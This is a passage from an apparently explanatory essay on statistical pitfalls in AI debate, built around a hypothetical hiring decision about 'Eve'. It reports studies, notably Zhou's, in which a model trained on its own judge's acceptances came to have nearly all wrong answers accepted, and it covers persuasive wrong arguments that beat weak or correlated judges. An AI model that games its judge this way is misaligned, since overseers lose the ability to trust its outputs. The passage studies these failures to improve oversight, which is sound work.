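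A very strong order effect also makes it hard to tell which answer has the advantage. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes that, at the extreme, the player favoured by the order wins regardless of ability. Suppose answer A wins 99 of 100 debates when its side speaks first and 2 of 100 when its side speaks second. A's average log-odds of winning are 0.35, but the margin of error is about 1.2 either way.

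**Other models.** If A's remaining lead is 0.9 with one debater model and 0.3 with another, the models differ in their leanings or in the arguments they find. Averaging over several models reduces the effect of these differences, but it can't remove the effect of an opinion they all hold. In the moral debates run by Carro and colleagues, the same stance usually won whichever of four models defended it.

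None of these comparisons separates E from S. A might have real support (S = 0.4) and arguments that are no easier to make than they should be (E = 0). Or the evidence might be evenly balanced (S = 0) and A's arguments easier to make than they should be (E = 0.4). The win rate in each order and the shift from the naive judge would be the same in both cases. They would also be the same if E were 1.4 and S were −1.0, even though the evidence would then clearly favour B.

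Changing the judge or the debaters may change E, since some judges follow technical arguments better than others. Comparing the results shows only how much E changes, not how large it is. If A leads by 0.4 with one judge and 0.7 with another, E is 0.3 larger with the second judge, but the two values could be 0 and 0.3, or 1.0 and 1.3.

To separate the two, the employer needs information that doesn't reach the judge through the arguments. Such information made a large difference in an experiment outside debate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had judge models accept or reject answers to grade-school mathematics problems. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking.

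That method worked because the judge could solve about 93% of those problems by itself. A judge that can't solve the problem has no answer of its own to compare. Eve's employer can't work out by reasoning alone whether Eve will do well, but she could call a former manager or give Eve a short test. Neither result would depend on how well a debater argued.

### A worked correction

Suppose the model debates itself 200 times about Eve. A wins 84 of 100 debates when it speaks first and 60 of 100 when it speaks second, a raw win rate of 72%. The naive judge picks A in 65 of 100 trials.

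| | Log-odds of A | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| A speaks first | 1.66 | 84% |
| A speaks second | 0.41 | 60% |
| Average of the two orders | 1.03 | 74% |
| Naive judge | 0.62 | 65% |
| Average minus naive judge | 0.41 | 60% |

The estimate of O is 0.63, half the difference between the two orders. If the answers were otherwise equal, the first speaker would win 65% of the debates. The comparable advantage is much smaller in chess, where Glickman estimates that White wins about 54.5% of decisive games between evenly matched players of average strength.

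After both corrections, A has a lead of 0.41, the equivalent of a 60% win rate. The sampling error in this figure comes from all three counts. The variance of a log-odds estimate is roughly one divided by the number of wins plus one divided by the number of losses:

- A first: 1/84 + 1/16 = 0.074
- A second: 1/60 + 1/40 = 0.042
- Naive judge: 1/65 + 1/35 = 0.044

Averaging the two orders gives a variance of (0.074 + 0.042)/4 = 0.029. Subtracting the naive log-odds adds 0.044 to the variance, for a total of 0.073 and a standard error of 0.27. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.94 in log-odds, or from about 47% to 72%. An even contest is still possible, although the raw rate of 72%, with an interval of roughly 65% to 78%, seemed to rule one out.

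More than half of the remaining variance comes from the naive trials, which also take the fewest resources to run. If all three rates stayed the same, 300 naive trials would be just enough to exclude an even contest, with no new debates. The naive trials should also present the two answers in both positions, or the naive judge's position bias will affect the correction.

Subtracting the full 0.62 assumes that the judge's prior opinion counts as much after three rounds of argument as before. If it counts only half as much, A's lead is 0.72, or 67%. An experimenter could estimate how much it still counts by comparing naive and debate log-odds over many questions, though the estimate would also reflect any opinion that the judge and the debaters have in common.

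The 0.41 still includes M, E and S. In the example about Eve's promise, the leaning was worth 100 Elo points, which is 0.58 in log-odds. Subtracting a leaning of that size as well would leave A at about 46%, slightly behind B.

If A had won all 100 debates in one order, its log-odds would be infinite and the calculation would fail. The same problem arises in tournaments when a player wins every game, and Cattelan's review lists corrections that keep the estimate finite. For a single win rate, one of these corrections amounts to adding half a win to each side. 100 wins and no losses then become 100.5 and 0.5, which gives log-odds of 5.3. The exact figure means little because it depends mostly on the size of the added half-win.

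### The record as evidence

Another way to use the record requires the results of similar debates on questions with known answers, but not separate values for M, E and S.

Suppose that on such questions A wins lopsidedly 60% of the time when A is right and 15% of the time when A is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. By Bayes' rule,

odds that A is right, given the record = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

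If the employer thought A and B equally likely beforehand, the odds of A rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If she had given A only a 25% chance, the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, or 57%.

When the two rates are equal, their ratio is 1 and the record should not change anyone's mind. This is true even if A wins lopsidedly on 90% of the questions where it is right, as long as it also does so on 90% of the questions where it is wrong. Interpreting the record therefore requires both rates.

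Zhou's experiment shows how the ratio can collapse. A small Qwen model wrote answers in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so only about 21% were correct. The same model judged the answers, and further training then favoured the ones it had accepted. (Zhou calls this self-play, but there was no opposing debater.)

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 96% | 97% |
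| Wrong answers accepted | 65% | 91% |
| Likelihood ratio of acceptance | 1.5 | 1.07 |

Before training, an accepted answer had about a 28% chance of being right. After training, the chance was about 21%, hardly different from that of an answer picked at random. The judge accepted right answers as often as before, so anyone who measured only that rate would have missed the change.

The employer must measure the known questions the same way as Eve's. If she counts Eve's record as lopsided because the raw win rate is 72%, the 60% and 15% figures for the known questions should also come from raw win rates, with the same debaters, judge and word limit. If she uses the corrected win rate of 60% instead, Eve's record may not count as lopsided.

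She also needs enough questions with known answers. Suppose the 60% and 15% come from 24 lopsided wins on 40 questions where A was right and 6 on 40 where it was wrong. The 95% interval for the likelihood ratio is about 1.8 to 8.7. If the odds were even before the debate, the chance that A is right could be anywhere from 65% to 90%. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only six lopsided wins for wrong answers.

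### Why 200 debates are not 200 pieces of evidence

Applying Bayes' rule to every debate separately can overstate the evidence for A, because A's record may be partly due to the judge's prior opinion. Suppose the right answer wins 60% of debates on average, so each win multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5. With 144 wins and 56 losses, A has 88 more wins than losses. Multiplying 1.5 by itself 88 times gives odds of about three quadrillion to one in A's favour.

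The debates are not independent, even once we know which answer is right. They all use the same question, debater model and judge, so the model's oversights and the judge's prior opinion carry over from one debate to the next.

The same issue arises when people make repeated choices. Cattelan's main example is a survey in which 303 students in Vienna chose between pairs of foreign universities. Students with good French were more likely to choose Paris. Asking one French speaker 200 times would give a precise estimate of that student's preference but very little information about the other 302. One solution is to give each person a random term for each option, so that all of that person's choices involving Paris share the same error.

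To add a similar term to the worked example, suppose the model's leaning and the ease of arguing vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and favour neither answer on average. The standard error of A's corrected lead then rises from 0.27 to 0.57, and the interval widens from 47–72% to about 33–82%. Even with a million debates and a million naive trials, it would be about 36–80%, because only new questions, debater models or judges can reduce the error that all the debates share.

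New judges help less if they make the same mistakes. Zhou also showed the Qwen model's answers to judges from two other families, Llama and Gemma. Before the training, the three judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. All three accepted the same wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with about 24% if their errors had been independent. A unanimous acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 1.7, compared with 2.9 for three independent judges with the same error rates. After the training, it multiplied the odds by only about 1.16.

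These were single answers with no opponent to criticise them, and a debate might expose some of the errors that all three judges missed. Letting the judges talk to each other can make matters worse. When copies of one model discussed the science and technology debates run by Carro and colleagues, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. This pattern reversed in panels of varied judges. It therefore seems better to collect each judge's verdict before any discussion.

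### Error rates from other questions

The likelihood ratio of 4 came from questions with known answers. Eve's case may not resemble those questions, and moral questions probably resemble them even less.

One reason is that people often go on disagreeing about a question because both sides have persuasive arguments, so wrong answers to contested questions are probably easier to argue for than wrong answers in a reading test. Suppose A still wins lopsidedly on 60% of the contested questions where it is right, but also on 45% of those where it is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.3, so a lopsided win raises the probability that A is right from 50% to only 57%, instead of the 80% suggested by the factual questions.

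The debaters' leanings may also have a different effect on moral and political questions than on factual ones. On factual questions a model usually leans toward the right answer, because it learned many facts in training, so its leaning helps the right answer win. On a moral or political question, its leaning may come from its developers or from the most common view in its training text. An equally strong leaning would then raise the favored answer's win rate without making that win rate better evidence.

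Error rates don't transfer reliably even between factual tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critic helped only some judges, and it recommends testing for the two conditions that made the difference before relying on debate. On a contested question, an experimenter can see whether the judge checks the critic's claims, but can't find out which of the two models is more often right, because there is no answer key.

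Eve's employer is in a better position than someone with a moral dilemma, because she could run debates about past applicants, using only what was in their files at the time, and compare the results with how those applicants turned out. If "interview" won by a wide margin for most of the good employees and few of the bad ones, she would have a likelihood ratio for questions much like hers.

The files would not be a fair sample, though, because she knows only how the people she hired turned out. If she rejected candidates whose files looked weak, she has few cases in which the debates might have wrongly favoured "don't interview". She should also remove names from the files, along with anything else that would let a model recall what happened to a candidate.

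### Whether the lead grows with stronger debaters

Another test is to use a stronger model for both debaters and see whether A's lead grows. If the evidence favours A, A's debater should find more of it and answer more of B's objections. B's debater will improve too, but it has less supporting evidence to find.

This test is based on the original proposal's comparison of debate with Go. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that good debaters anticipate how each line of argument will end. Stronger debaters should do this better.

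The test also has the practical advantage of not needing naive trials. The judge is the same for both models, so if its prior opinion adds the same amount to both win rates, subtracting one rate from the other removes it. The subtraction also removes any order effect of constant size. However, the comparison takes many debates. If A wins 60% with the weaker model and 68% with the stronger one, it takes about 280 debates with each to distinguish the increase from chance.

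The best experimental support comes from Khan and colleagues, whose more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when defending correct answers. The model that picked their best drafts couldn't see the story or the correct answer, so selecting for persuasion alone helped the correct side more. Khan's group repeated the tournament with two other judge models and again found that correct answers had the advantage, although the judges' ratings differed.

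Kenton and colleagues found weaker support, with no clear trend on closed tasks. Picking the best of four drafts seemed to make a debater more persuasive but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The closed tasks may be the closer comparison for Eve, since the judge could read her file.

A wrong answer could also pass the test in several ways.

**More consistent debates.** Suppose the judge's final log-odds average 0.3 in favour of A, only because of its prior opinion, and vary from debate to debate with a standard deviation of 1. A wins 62% of the debates. If the stronger model argues more consistently and the standard deviation halves, A wins 73%, although its average lead hasn't changed. The judge's prior therefore doesn't cancel when the two win rates are compared. If the judge reports probabilities, comparing its average log-odds instead would avoid this mistake.

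**Better use of an unfair advantage.** A skilled debater can get more out of a good story or a favourable speaking position. Glickman found a small effect of this kind in 24,888 games from the US Chess Open. Between equal players, White's share of decisive games rose from about 54.5% for average players to 55.4% for strong ones. The 95% interval for this trend only just excludes zero, and AlphaZero's results with more thinking time showed the opposite trend. Still, an advantage unrelated to truth can grow with skill. Running both speaking orders at each skill level would control for speaking position, but not for the story of how Eve repaired the hospital's computers.

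**Stronger or more widely shared opinions.** The stronger model is often a newer one with different training, so A's lead may grow only because the newer model favors A more strongly. Khan's group compared one model with and without extra drafts, which reduces this problem because both versions start from the same training, though choosing among drafts could still bring out a leaning.

Some flaws stay hidden even when the debaters are stronger. If no file mentions the colleague who wrote Eve's project, a stronger debater for B still can't cite him, while a stronger debater for A can describe the project more vividly. An obfuscated argument can have the same effect.

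Khan's result also concerns an average, and an average can rise while some wrong answers become harder to beat. Suppose the correct side's win rate goes from 78% to 90% on four questions out of five, and from 38% to 20% on the rest. Its average rises from 70% to 76%, even though the wrong side's win rate on that last fifth of questions rises from 62% to 80%.

In this example, every answer that was ahead with the weaker debaters increased its lead with the stronger ones, whether it was right or wrong, so passing the test leaves a leading answer's chance of being right unchanged at 80%. A growing lead is useful evidence only if right answers extend their leads more often than wrong answers that were also ahead.

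An experimenter could measure this on questions with known answers by taking those where one side already leads and counting how often the lead grows. If it grew for 70% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones, a growing lead would double the odds that the leading answer was right. Published counts like these are hard to find, and the Elo ratings from Khan's and Kenton's groups can't be used to tell which individual leads grew.
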